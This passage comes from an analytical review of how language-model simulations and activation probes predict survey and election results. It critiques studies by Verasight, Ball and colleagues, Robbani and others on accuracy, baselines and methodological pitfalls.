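| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
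| Average error toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing that average | about 6.0 points | about 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row isn't in the report but follows from the first two, because

RMSE² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors around that average)²

Removing the simulation's shared lean of 5.7 points from its error of 8.3 leaves about 6.0 (the square root of 8.3² − 5.7²). About half of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from a lean toward Republicans across all the races. The rest, roughly one point, reflects how well each method distinguished between the states. With only 14 races, that difference is small, and so is a difference of one correctly predicted winner. The polls were more accurate here, but by a small enough margin that another election could reverse the result.

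*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that preelection polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The simulation understated it more. A likely reason is that its population was calibrated to 2024, when Trump won, and the model did not move enough voters away from that starting point. The largest errors were among young voters, independents who leaned toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024, for whom past votes and party loyalty are the least useful predictors. This result fits Silver's warning that a model would miss a shift in opinion.

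Verasight also compared the simulated subgroups with estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The correlation was 0.79, so the simulation mostly got the direction of demographic divides right, but it understated their size. The correlation doesn't reflect that understatement, because it would still be 1 if the simulation halved every real difference between groups. In Pew's test, by contrast, the simulation exaggerated differences. Verasight's use of probabilities may partly explain the contrast, since a persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic counts as 0.6 of a Democratic vote instead of a whole one.

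Verasight has a commercial interest in synthetic polls failing. It couldn't influence the votes, and it committed to its predictions in advance, but it chose which simulation to test, and a company that sells simulations might have built a better one. On the other hand, this simulation also used data from human surveys, in the form of Pew's figures on party identification. Neither the RMSE nor the count of winners shows how much the language model added to that information. A third set of predictions, from a conventional statistical model given the same population table, 2024 results and party figures, would have helped show this.

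An academic forecast of the same elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives. They gave their personas synthetic biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news. The personas then decided whether to vote and for whom, in several steps modelled on psychological research into how people answer surveys. The researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification to turn the answers into national and district estimates. The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

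The 10-point gap is between the simulation and the polls rather than the election result, and the polls underestimated the Democrats. The simulation would have been more accurate than the polls only if the Democrats had won by more than 13.7 points, the midpoint between the two estimates. If the House polls were off by 3.8 points, as the Senate averages were in Verasight's test, the simulation overstated the margin by about 6 points.

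Jonaitis and colleagues note that the richer personas moved the estimate in the correct direction, toward the Democrats, compared with purely demographic ones. This is weak evidence that the added detail made the personas more realistic, because Li, Chen and colleagues had found that model-written detail moved simulated votes toward the Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024, whoever won. In a good year for Democrats, the same drift would look like an improvement. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the method's persistent problems and do not claim to have shown that it predicts accurately.

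Two simulations of the same election therefore leaned in opposite directions. They covered different chambers and used different benchmarks, but the contrast makes it hard to argue that language models have a consistent partisan lean that a pollster could subtract. How the researchers built the personas seems to matter at least as much as any lean in the models.

### Familiar questions and new ones

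Verasight describes elections as arguably the best case for simulation, because party loyalty explains most votes and news reports and polls discuss voting constantly. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) tested a system called THESEUS, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, which lack these advantages, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. More data and bigger models did not help.

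The 12.8-point figure is the worst case, not an average, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The pattern is still unwelcome for pollsters, because the simulation did best on questions that many other polls already answer, such as Trump's approval rating. A simulation is valuable for questions that nobody has asked, and its accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on those.

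Other tests have gone better. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reported on research led by the London School of Economics and New York University that compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using responses from 7,755 people in the UK. The platform's results closely matched those of the human panels. This is a sensible test for a market researcher who would use the simulation in place of an online sample. It is a less demanding test of public opinion, because some of the panels were opt-in, meaning that people had volunteered to join. Such panels can differ from the population, and a simulation that resembles them may share their errors.

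Models have also done very well on survey questions about trust. Synthetic answers from several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, reached accuracy and F1 scores above 0.90 against a random sample of the population. The match was closest for people aged 45 to 59 and varied a lot between questions. These models are older than GPT-6-sol, so an older model can score higher than a newer one if its questions are easier. Accuracy above 90% is less impressive when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and only a comparison with always guessing the most common answer would show how much the personas contributed.

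### Predicting one person's answers

Digital twins are meant to reproduce each person's answers as well as the overall total. If they did, a researcher could ask them any question and add up their answers for any subgroup. Researchers at Columbia Business School tested this idea in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions.

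The dataset's creators had reported that their twins predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved in reproducing their own earlier answers. But the twins replicated only about half of the experimental effects tested, and those experiments were well known enough that the model's training data might have included descriptions of them.

Relative figures like the 88% need careful interpretation because guessing also scores high. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, giving everyone the most common answer was 75% as accurate as the participants themselves (59.3% against 79.5%), so the useful range is 75% to 100%.

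The Columbia team therefore used new questions and compared the twins with simpler prompts. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, GPT-4.1 received about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including cognitive tests, financial decisions and personality measures. The people and their twins then answered 164 new questions on subjects such as spreading fake news and applying for jobs.

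| Information about the person | Accuracy (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 |
| None | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Full profile | 0.748 |

Random answers already score 0.629, presumably because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. With the full profile, the model scored 0.119 higher than random. It gained 0.105 of that with no information about the person, so most of the improvement came from predicting how people in general would answer. Demographic facts added 0.012, and the rest of the profile added 0.002.

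The profile looks somewhat more useful when measured by correlation. The twins' answers correlated with the people's at 0.197 with the full profile and 0.145 with demographics alone. Correlation can rise while accuracy stays almost the same, because a twin may correctly answer a little above or below the average without getting closer to the person's actual answer. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation in the people's. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia, compared this correlation to the one between a person's height and intelligence.

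The errors were also systematic. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a press summary, reports that the twins drifted toward stereotypes, such as by answering as an average woman instead of a particular one, and were more accurate for people with high education and income. That agrees with Ratto's results for groups, which came from newer models. According to InternetUA, the twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political and religious views. The twins trusted others more than the people they simulated did, accepted targeted advertising and hiring by algorithm more readily, and reported spending less time on TikTok and Netflix. They also did better on questions with a logical trap or a factual answer. This is an error too, because a twin should get a question wrong if the person it simulates does, and a more capable model could make it worse.

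These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that interviews and survey answers raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over a demographic persona. Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which may explain part of the difference. The questions probably explain part of it too. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from interviews and other attitudes, whereas the Columbia twins had to use test scores and financial decisions to predict answers on subjects the profile might hardly cover. Separating the two explanations would require running Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions with the same profiles.

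## Whether reading activations predicts votes better than asking

So far, simulated voters have voted by answering a prompt. Ball and colleagues also predicted votes from the activations that the same prompt produces, a method they call *mechanistic forecasting*, and checked whether these predictions or the prompted answers came closer to surveys of real voters. They tested the method on six national elections: Canada in 2019, New Zealand in 2020, Germany and the Netherlands in 2021, and the United Kingdom and the United States in 2024. The seven models were Qwen3-14B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

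Jahanparast and colleagues fitted their probes to survey answers, but Ball and colleagues fitted theirs only to the policy positions of parties. If the readings from Ball and colleagues' probes match how people vote, the link between kinds of voters and parties has to come from the model.

The researchers analysed more than 24 million configurations, which are combinations of models, personal traits, parties and prompts, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Predicts Voting Decisions* (2026). For example, the traits in the US prompt allow about 37,800 different personas, and running each with ten wordings and seven models gives 2.6 million runs. The researchers varied the inputs thoroughly, but they had only six elections to predict.

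### From party positions to votes

The first step uses the party probes described earlier. Each prompt for fitting them asks which party on a shuffled list took the stated position, and Ball and colleagues average the activations over its tokens, using layers between 50% and 90% of the way through the model. If x̄ is the average and W the probe's weights, the probability that the text comes from the party is

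1 / (1 + exp(−W·x̄))

The weights W define a direction that distinguishes this party's positions from those of the others.

Next they look for the parts of the model that write in that direction. An MLP, the second part of each layer, contains thousands of units. Unit i has a *key* kᵢ, which determines what the unit responds to, and a *value vector* vᵢ, which is what it adds to the residual stream. The MLP's update is

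Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

where x is the unit's input and f is a fixed non-linear function. The value vectors are parameters of the model and never change with the prompt. Only the coefficients mᵢ do. If a persona is retired instead of employed, each unit adds more or less of the same vector.

To find a party's vectors, Ball and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between W and every value vector. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In each layer, they keep the vectors whose similarity is more than 2.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the values. These vectors point strongly toward the party's direction or strongly away from it.

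A vector can resemble the probe without affecting the model's answer, so they test each one by reversing its sign. They compute

log p(party | x) − log p(party | x − 2mᵢvᵢ)

where p is the probability of the party's name as the next token. Subtracting mᵢvᵢ once would delete the unit's contribution, and subtracting it twice replaces the contribution with its opposite. They keep the vector only if the reversal lowers the median log-probability of the party's name on held-out data. Since coefficients can be negative, a vector that points away from the party's direction can pass too.

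Ball and colleagues give each persona an age group, gender, education, income, employment status and ideology, and a view on immigration and on inequality. Two of them wrote five wordings of the prompt by hand in German and made a second version of each with the sentences in a different order, for ten in total. Native speakers checked the translations. For every persona and wording, the researchers add up how strongly the prompt activates a party's vectors. They then average these sums over the ten wordings and over all personas with a given trait, weighting the personas to match the survey.

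The comparison estimate uses the same personas and prompts but takes the probability of each party's name from the model's output. Both estimates therefore use the same survey figures on who the voters are.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two parties, Red and Blue, and three personas. The activations in this made-up table are already averages over the ten wordings.

| Persona | Share of electorate | Red activation | Blue activation | Probability of Red in the output |
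|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young student | 20% | 8 | 2 | 100% |
| Young worker | 20% | 4 | 6 | 80% |
| Pensioner | 60% | 4 | 6 | 20% |

Red's average activation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, and Blue's is 5.2, so the internal reading gives Red 48% of the vote. The output also gives Red 48% (0.2 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%).

The two estimates differ on what share of Red's voters are young. In the internal reading, the young personas account for 2.4 of Red's 4.8 units of activation, or 50%. In the output, they account for 36 of Red's 48 percentage points, or 75%. If the survey found that 45% of Red voters were young, the internal reading would be off by a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 and the output by 0.30.

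Ball and colleagues define

Δ = output's distance − internal reading's distance

and count a win for the internal reading whenever Δ is positive. Here Δ is 0.25. Their *win rate* is the share of such comparisons that the internal reading wins, so two equally good methods would each win about half.

### What the checks and comparisons found

The probes were very accurate on held-out party statements, while untrained random directions did about as well as chance. The probes' held-out accuracy would be inflated if different wordings of the same statement appeared in both the training and held-out sets, but correcting for this would be unlikely to eliminate such a large gap.

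The value vectors are harder to interpret. For Qwen3-14B, Ball and colleagues list the tokens that each party's vectors most resemble. Some make political sense, such as "left" for Germany's Die Linke and for Kamala Harris, and "socialist" for New Zealand's Labour Party. Others seem to reflect spelling. The list for New Zealand's National Party includes "utilus", "avigator" and "omencl", which would complete *Nautilus*, *navigator* and *nomenclature*. The list for Canada's Conservatives includes "ellation", "nect" and "apult", as in *constellation*, *connect* and *catapult*. Germany's liberal Free Democrats and the Dutch far-right Forum for Democracy share their top three tokens, including "Fridays" and "(F".

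Some of the vectors may therefore reflect the spelling of a party's name more than its politics. The sign test wouldn't remove them, since it keeps any vector that makes the name more likely. A few tokens per party from one model aren't enough to show how common this is. Ball and colleagues attribute the less readable lists to party information being spread over many vectors.

Another test used 1,280 prompts with the usual personas but a question unrelated to politics, such as which ice cream flavour the person would order. Strengthening the selected vectors raised the scores of party names, while strengthening random vectors by the same amount had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the vectors promote party names, but only the comparison with surveys can test whether a persona activates them in proportion to how such people vote.

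In that comparison, the internal reading often came closer than the output, but its win rate varied with the model, the country and the trait:

| Trait | Higher win rates | Lower or mixed win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education, employment | United States, United Kingdom | New Zealand |
| Household income | Canada | United States |
| Ideology | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
| View on immigration | New Zealand | Germany |

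Demographic traits showed the largest and most consistent gains, while results for ideology and issue positions varied more by country. Ball and colleagues suggest that a trait like age is only diffusely related to politics, so its effects are better preserved in the activations than in a single answer. A persona's stated ideology, by contrast, already has an obvious effect on the output.

In most countries, the internal reading's win rate was higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Ball and colleagues conclude that tuning moves the models' answers away from the survey results. That seems right, but it also means part of the internal reading's advantage comes from the answers getting worse, so a higher win rate doesn't show that the readings improved.

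The probes learned from party data that the output-based estimate did not have, which might have explained their gains. Ball and colleagues tested this by putting examples from the same data into the prompt before the persona. The resulting answers were much more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than mechanistic forecasting for most parties. The comparison still favours the probes somewhat, because they learned from the whole dataset while each prompt contained only one example per party.

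*Paper Alert* (2026), a summary by SODA Lab, the Munich research group to which some of the paper's authors belong, reports that the internal information improved accuracy. The paper itself concludes only that this information can improve accuracy in some settings. It also notes that the calculation of each vector's effect is a first-order approximation, which may miss interactions between layers. Co-author Simeon Allmendinger told the University of Bayreuth that the method should complement surveys and that surveys remain indispensable for underrepresented groups.

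### How a group votes and who votes for a party

Ball and colleagues use two kinds of conditional probability. P(party | category) is the share of a group that votes for a party, and P(category | party) is the share of a party's voters who belong to the group. They can be quite different. In the worked example, suppose that 54% of young people and 44% of pensioners really vote Red. Bayes' rule then gives

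P(young | Red) = P(Red | young) × P(young) / P(Red) = 0.54 × 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.45

An election forecaster mainly needs P(party | category), which silicon sampling adds up over groups to get a party's vote. The win rates in the table above are for P(category | party), the make-up of each party's voters. A method can estimate that make-up accurately and still get the election badly wrong. If all the Red activations in the example were half as large, the young would still account for half of them, and the internal reading's distance from the survey would stay at 0.05, but Red's share of the vote would fall from 48% to 32%.

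An internal reading that ignores the persona can also score well. Suppose all three personas activated Red's vectors equally. Red's voters would then have the same ages as the electorate, 40% young and 60% old, and the distance from the survey's 45% would again be 0.05. This reading contains no information about how age affects voting, but it scores as well as the original reading and much better than the output.

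The reading succeeds because the weights already supply the right mix of ages and the reading does not distort it. Where a party's voters resemble the whole electorate in age or education, this is enough to beat an output that exaggerates the differences. It would work less well for ideology, which differs greatly between parties' voters. The strong results for demographic traits could therefore come partly from activations responding too little to a persona's demographics, rather than representing their effects well.

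An earlier study by the same researchers, *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025), makes this a serious possibility. It applied a first version of the method to the 2021 German election, using 14 models. It used *normalised entropy* to measure how evenly each group's estimated vote was spread over six parties, where 0 means one party gets every vote and 1 means all get the same share. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy of the internal readings stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 for every persona group. Among real voters, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 across ideological groups alone.

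That study also combined the readings into national vote shares. Most base models overestimated support for the AfD, a right-wing populist party, while the instruction-tuned versions shifted toward the centre-right CDU and other parties. One base model, Qwen2.5-7B, came very close to the real distribution. Ball and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the activations showed systematic distortions, and urged caution about using models for opinion research.

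The more optimistic 2026 paper doesn't really contradict this. It covers more elections and selects vectors more carefully than the first version, which took the 20 best aligned with each probe. But its test is easier to pass. The 2025 study compared the internal readings with real voters, while the 2026 study tests whether those readings are closer to real voters than the model's output is, which can be true even if the readings are poor estimates. A baseline that gives every party the same mix of voters as the whole electorate would show how much of the advantage depends on telling personas apart.

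### What a forecaster could know before the vote

Ball and colleagues also report errors in P(party | category), but in a form that favors the internal reading. Their chart starts from the error of the output-based estimate and highlights the improvement from switching to the internal reading in cases where it is closer to the survey. They rightly call these gains potential, because nobody could identify those cases without the survey results.

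Picking whichever of two estimates turns out closer to the true result reduces the average error even if the second estimate is bad. Suppose the error in the model's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points, and a second method's error is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points. Their average errors are 5 and 10 points, and the second method is closer only a quarter of the time. Taking the closer estimate each time still gives an average error of 4.2 points, so the second method appears to reduce the error by 17%.

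Ball and colleagues found that for nearly every party and model, some internal estimate improved the prediction for at least some groups. By the same reasoning, almost any alternative to the output would do that. The win rates avoid this problem because they count losses as well as wins, but they give a tiny win the same weight as a large loss. Ball and colleagues also plot the full distributions of Δ, which are more informative than either.

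They propose a rule for when to use the internal reading, also based on normalised entropy, this time of the output's estimate of how a party's voters are distributed across the categories of a trait. If the entropy exceeds 0.85, meaning that no age group or income level dominates, the forecaster switches to the internal reading. This is the right kind of rule because a forecaster can compute the entropy from the model's output before anyone votes.

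The evidence for switching from asking to reading activations when entropy is high is weaker than the rule implies. Ball and colleagues used a regression to relate entropy to the size of the improvement, but they focused on cases where reading activations did better (positive Δ), which left out the losses. In a hypothetical example, switching at high entropy improves half the cases by 4 points and worsens the other half by 6, while switching at low entropy improves half by 1 point and worsens the other half by 1. A regression on the improvements alone would show them growing with entropy, but always switching at high entropy would lose 1 point on average.

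They also checked the rule more directly by switching to the internal reading for traits above the 0.85 threshold and calculating the median change in error. They report consistent gains across traits. This is better evidence because the chart shows increases in error as well as reductions. However, the check still concerns P(category | party), and the threshold needs testing on elections that weren't used to choose it. A researcher could do this with the existing data by setting the threshold on five of the elections, applying it to the sixth, and repeating this for each one.

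The rule may also mostly restate the finding about demographic traits. With two genders, a party whose voters are 72% male has an entropy of about 0.86, so most parties would pass. Ideology has five categories, and a left-wing party whose voters split 50%, 35%, 10%, 4% and 1% from left to right has an entropy of only 0.70. The rule would therefore often select demographic traits and reject ideology. In the worked example, it would also reject age because the output's 75/25 split has an entropy of 0.81. The forecaster would then keep the output and miss the improvement.

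Ball and colleagues say that internal readings help most when the output's probabilities are spread out, but also that they help when these probabilities are concentrated on a few options. Both can be true if they describe different distributions. A model that gives nearly all its probability to one party, whatever the persona, is overconfident about the vote. But its estimate of who votes for that party follows the ages and incomes of the personas, and so has high entropy. The rule measures only this second distribution, so a forecaster might do better with a rule that measured both.

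All six elections were over before the study began, so the models' training text may include the results, especially for the four held between 2019 and 2021. It may also include analysis of who voted for whom, which is what the surveys measure. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech elections, argues that such coverage explicitly connects demographics with votes, so models only need to compress a relationship others have already described. This would explain why activations contain useful associations between people and parties. It also fits Ball and colleagues' view that the readings don't show that a model holds preferences.

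*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge was available at the time. The paper's remedy is to break a model's written reasoning into claims and check the date of each. This doesn't work for activation readings, because they come without written reasoning.

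Hindsight can also enter through the researchers' choices. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that people who write questions about past events already know what became important later. The 2025 study of the German election fitted its probes to party statements from January 2021 to December 2024, but the election was in September 2021, so a forecaster could not have used the statements made after the vote. Those statements may have made little difference, since parties change their programmes slowly.

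Testing on an election that hasn't happened yet would avoid all of these problems. Researchers would have to publish the value vectors, the prompts and the entropy threshold in advance. They would also have to choose the mix of personas without a post-election survey, using a census or earlier polls and a guess about turnout. Ball and colleagues took the mix from the same surveys they used to judge the estimates. That is fair for comparing two methods that use the same mix, but it makes both look more accurate than they would have been before the vote.

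## Whether the hidden knowledge tells groups apart, and whether the model uses it

An estimate of a party's views read from the model's internal representations can be closer to survey results than the model's answers are, even if it doesn't distinguish between personas. Probes for survey answers have the same weakness. A group's answer to a question is the average across all groups plus the group's difference from that average. A probe that learned only to predict the average from the question's wording could be more accurate than the model's answers without revealing any hidden knowledge about specific groups, such as Catholics or college graduates.

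Suppose that 70% of group A and 50% of group B support a policy:

| | Group A | Group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 70% | 50% | |
| Model's answer | 95% | 85% | 30 points |
| Probe | 60% | 60% | 10 points |

The probe's error is a third of the error in the model's answers, but its estimates give no information about the difference between the groups. The model's answers put the groups in the right order and show half of the real gap. Anyone who compared only the errors would conclude that the activations contain better information about groups than the answers do.

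In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated the two parts for simulated individuals in four datasets by subtracting each question's average human answer from both the real and the predicted answers. They then measured how well the remainders matched. The predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation among people. Giving everyone the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, including the election data that Argyle and colleagues had used. These tests used the model's answers, but probes of its internal representations need the same separation.

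### Controls for what a probe has learned

The oldest control is to fit a second probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and called the difference *selectivity*. If selectivity is low, the probe may be flexible enough to learn almost anything, and its accuracy is poor evidence about the model.

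Subtracting accuracy on random labels doesn't correct for the probe alone, because that accuracy also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the probes read a randomised model instead of a trained one. For opinions, random labels also destroy both the question averages and the group differences, so a probe that scores higher on the real labels could have learned either.

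Shuffling labels only within each group can test whether a probe detects more than group membership. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task. States from some positions in the reasoning succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual states and their outcomes. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than their controls.

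For an opinion probe, the equivalent is to shuffle the survey results among the groups within each question. Each question's average stays the same, but the results for Catholics may now be labeled "atheists". If a probe fitted to the shuffled results predicts the real ones as well as the original probe did, the original probe's accuracy doesn't come from telling groups apart.

Researchers can also shuffle the predictions among participants afterwards. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant with the predictions made for someone else in the same study, the share of variation explained in one dataset fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. So the personas contributed a little real information about individuals.

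Calibrating the model's answers is a way to test whether the probe only corrects overconfidence. Robbani did this by adjusting the temperature and showed that the probe does more than that in Mistral-7B, but this test doesn't show that the probe tells groups apart.

The most demanding comparison is with a *group-blind baseline*, which predicts one group's answers from other groups' real answers to the same question and ignores who is being asked. If a probe can't beat it, the probe's accuracy may come entirely from information about the question, not the group. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) gives a good reason for leaving such baselines out of practical tests, which is that they need real answers to the question being simulated, and a pollster with a new question has none. The baseline can still show what kind of information a probe has found,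 even when it can't be used for forecasting.

### A map of 169 groups

Robbani first looked for group differences without a probe. The study covers 169 groups, each combining two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The groups come from six pairs of traits, and each had at least 30 respondents in the Pew surveys. For every two groups defined by the same pair of traits, Robbani averaged the Wasserstein distance between their answers over up to 300 questions, which produced a table of distances between groups.

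Robbani built a second table from the activations of Mistral-7B. Each prompt described a group without asking an opinion question, and Robbani recorded the activations at the last token in 1,089 places: the residual stream at each depth, the output of each MLP, and each of the 1,024 attention heads. The distance between two groups was the cosine distance between their activations, which is 0 when the activations point the same way. Robbani then computed the Spearman correlation between the two tables, which is high if the groups that answer most differently also have the most different activations.

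This calculation doesn't fit weights to survey answers, so the objection to supervised probes doesn't apply. However, the best of 1,024 heads will look good by luck. With the group labels shuffled, the best head's correlation could plausibly reach 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the traits. Robbani therefore chose heads using some of the prompts or groups and scored them on the rest. The corrected correlations reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party and for those defined by education and income, but were only 0.21 to 0.32 for those defined by race and religion.

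Attention heads generally gave better maps than the residual stream. One head in layer 11 did significantly better than chance for all six pairs of traits. The names of the groups explain part of its success. Income bands, for example, have a natural order that any text encoder might pick up. A small sentence encoder given only the group names produced maps with correlations of 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani controlled for the effect of the names, the head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35, but its correlations stayed clearly above chance for every pair except race and religion.

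The result for race with religion was also unstable, since rewording the prompt changed the correlation at the best head for those traits from 0.16 to 0.45. Robbani repeated the mapping with Qwen3-8B-Base and two related models that other researchers had trained further to simulate human behaviour. In all three models, all six pairs except race with religion passed the correction for selection. The ten billion tokens of simulation training hardly changed the map.

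These correlations come from prompts without a question, but survey prompts always contain one. When Robbani added opinion questions, the layer 11 head's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party, and from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. It rose only for race and religion, from 0.33 to 0.49.

An accurate map of the distances between groups can place Democrats far from Republicans, but it doesn't show which party is more in favour of a border wall. To get that right, a model has to combine what it has learned about the group with the content of the question.

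### The probe against other groups' answers

To test this on particular questions, Robbani fitted linear probes to predict each group's answer distribution from activations in layer 11, using 250 questions for each pair of traits. Robbani left out one group at a time and fitted the probe on the others, including their answers to the same questions.

The probes were 22–30% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. For age and party, the average Wasserstein distance was:

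| Estimate | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.300 |
| Probe | 0.211 |
| Group-blind baseline | 0.133 |

The probe reduced the error by 30%, while a baseline that averaged the other groups' answers reduced it by 56%. For education and income, the distance was 0.234 for the probe and 0.135 for the baseline. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the probe was trained on the same answers that the baseline averaged.

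The probe could contain useful information about which groups differ from the average, even though it lost to the baseline. The baseline looks up the average for each question, whereas the probe has to approximate 250 averages from 128 inputs with one set of weights, so it may have lost because it approximates those averages poorly.

Robbani therefore also checked whether the estimates ranked the groups correctly on each question. Leaving out one group at a time can reverse the ranking. Suppose support for a policy is 40%, 50% and 60% in three groups. Estimating each group's support as the average of the other two gives 55%, 50% and 45%, which reverses the true order. A probe trained on the remaining groups can show some of the same reversal, so Robbani split the groups into halves instead.

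The probe on all of layer 11 then correlated with the real rankings of the groups at only 0.02 to 0.07 on average, depending on the traits. The model's own answers did at least as well, at 0.06 to 0.11. Sampling error in the surveys can't explain such low numbers, since two simulated samples of the same groups agreed at 0.81 to 0.86. The probe's advantage came almost entirely from predicting how people in general answer each question.

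Simple algebra shows how this can happen in a model with a good map. Suppose the activations were just the sum of a part g for the group and a part q for the question. A linear probe with weights θ would then compute

θ·(g + q) = θ·g + θ·q

The group's contribution, θ·g, is the same for every question. If it put Democrats above Republicans on support for gun control, it would also put them above Republicans on support for a border wall. A linear probe can order the groups correctly on both questions only if the model has already combined group and question in the activations the probe takes as input.

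For individuals, much depends on this combination. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked people the same questions twice, and estimated that 61% of the variation around the question averages was stable. A general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people accounted for only 6 of those 61 percentage points. The other 55 were specific to particular questions, and persona-prompted models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation.

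Some doubt remains about Mistral-7B because Robbani fitted probes only in layers 1 and 11. In the study by Jahanparast and colleagues, probe accuracy was still rising at layer 11 and levelled off around layer 15, so the model may finish combining group and question after layer 11. Robbani also reduced each layer's 4,096 activations to the 128 combinations that varied most, which could discard small differences between groups. Repeating the ranking test in later layers, without that reduction, would check both possibilities with little compute.

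### New groups and new questions

Robbani, and Jahanparast and colleagues, both found that probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, but they held out different parts of the data. Robbani's test resembles the problem of a pollster who has asked a question but reached too few people in one group. The pollster already has the other groups' answers, and averaging them is simpler and more accurate than using the probe.

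Jahanparast and colleagues held out questions, so their probes could not have copied the average answer. This makes their 52–66% improvement better evidence that activations help predict opinion on a new question. But a probe that made the same good estimate for all 22 groups could produce a large improvement, so the figure doesn't show how much the probes learned about any one group.

The existing predictions could settle whether the probe's improvement came from telling groups apart or only from telling questions apart. A researcher would average the probe's estimates over the 22 groups for each test question, give every group that average, and recalculate the error. If the error rose a lot, the probe had found real differences between groups on questions it had never seen, but if it hardly rose, the improvement came from differences between questions. Holding out groups and questions together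 would be a stricter test, because the probe could then use neither other groups' answers to the same question nor the same group's answers to other questions.

Fine-tuning can also make simulated people more varied while making them resemble their human counterparts less. Ahn and colleagues compared two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers with the original versions. In one dataset, the answers became less homogeneous, with their spread rising from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the stable, question-specific differences between people that the model recovered fell from 4.3% of the variation to 1.7%. In the other dataset, they fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. Someone measuring only the overall spread would have mistaken this change for an improvement.

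### Whether the answers depend on the group

Even if the activations contain a fairly accurate map of groups, the model might make little use of it. Robbani first tried the simplest test, which was to replace the whole identity in the prompt. If the prompt says "Republican aged 65 or over" instead of "Democrat aged 18 to 29", the answers should move toward those of older Republicans. On average they moved by about 0.004 in Wasserstein distance, compared with a total error of about 0.37, which is where Robbani's figure of under 2% comes from.

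Dividing by the error makes the response look especially small, because most of the error has nothing to do with groups. It is better to compare the response with the real differences between groups. For age and party, the group-blind baseline missed by 0.133. A group's average distance from the other groups is at least its distance from their average, so a perfect model's predictions would move by at least about 0.133 when the identity changed. Mistral-7B's moved by about 0.009 for those groups, roughly 7% of that minimum, so identity had little effect by this measure too.

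The instruction-tuned version's answers moved slightly more, by 3.9% of its error, compared with 3.2% for the base model on the same questions. They also moved in the right direction more often. In 64% of pairs, its answers for a group were closer to that group's real answers than to the other group's. But its overall error was much larger, at 0.66 compared with 0.37 for the base model.

Robbani then applied *activation patching* to the base model, copying activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another. In a run whose prompt described group A, Robbani replaced the output of all 32 attention heads in a layer, at the words giving the identity, with the output recorded for group B. If the model uses that layer's information about identity, its answers should move toward those of group B. The table compares the results with the accuracy of the maps. The last column gives the probability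 of getting as consistent an effect at layer 11 by chance alone.

| Groups defined by | Corrected correlation of the map | Effect of replacing the identity, as a share of error | Chance probability for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
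| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

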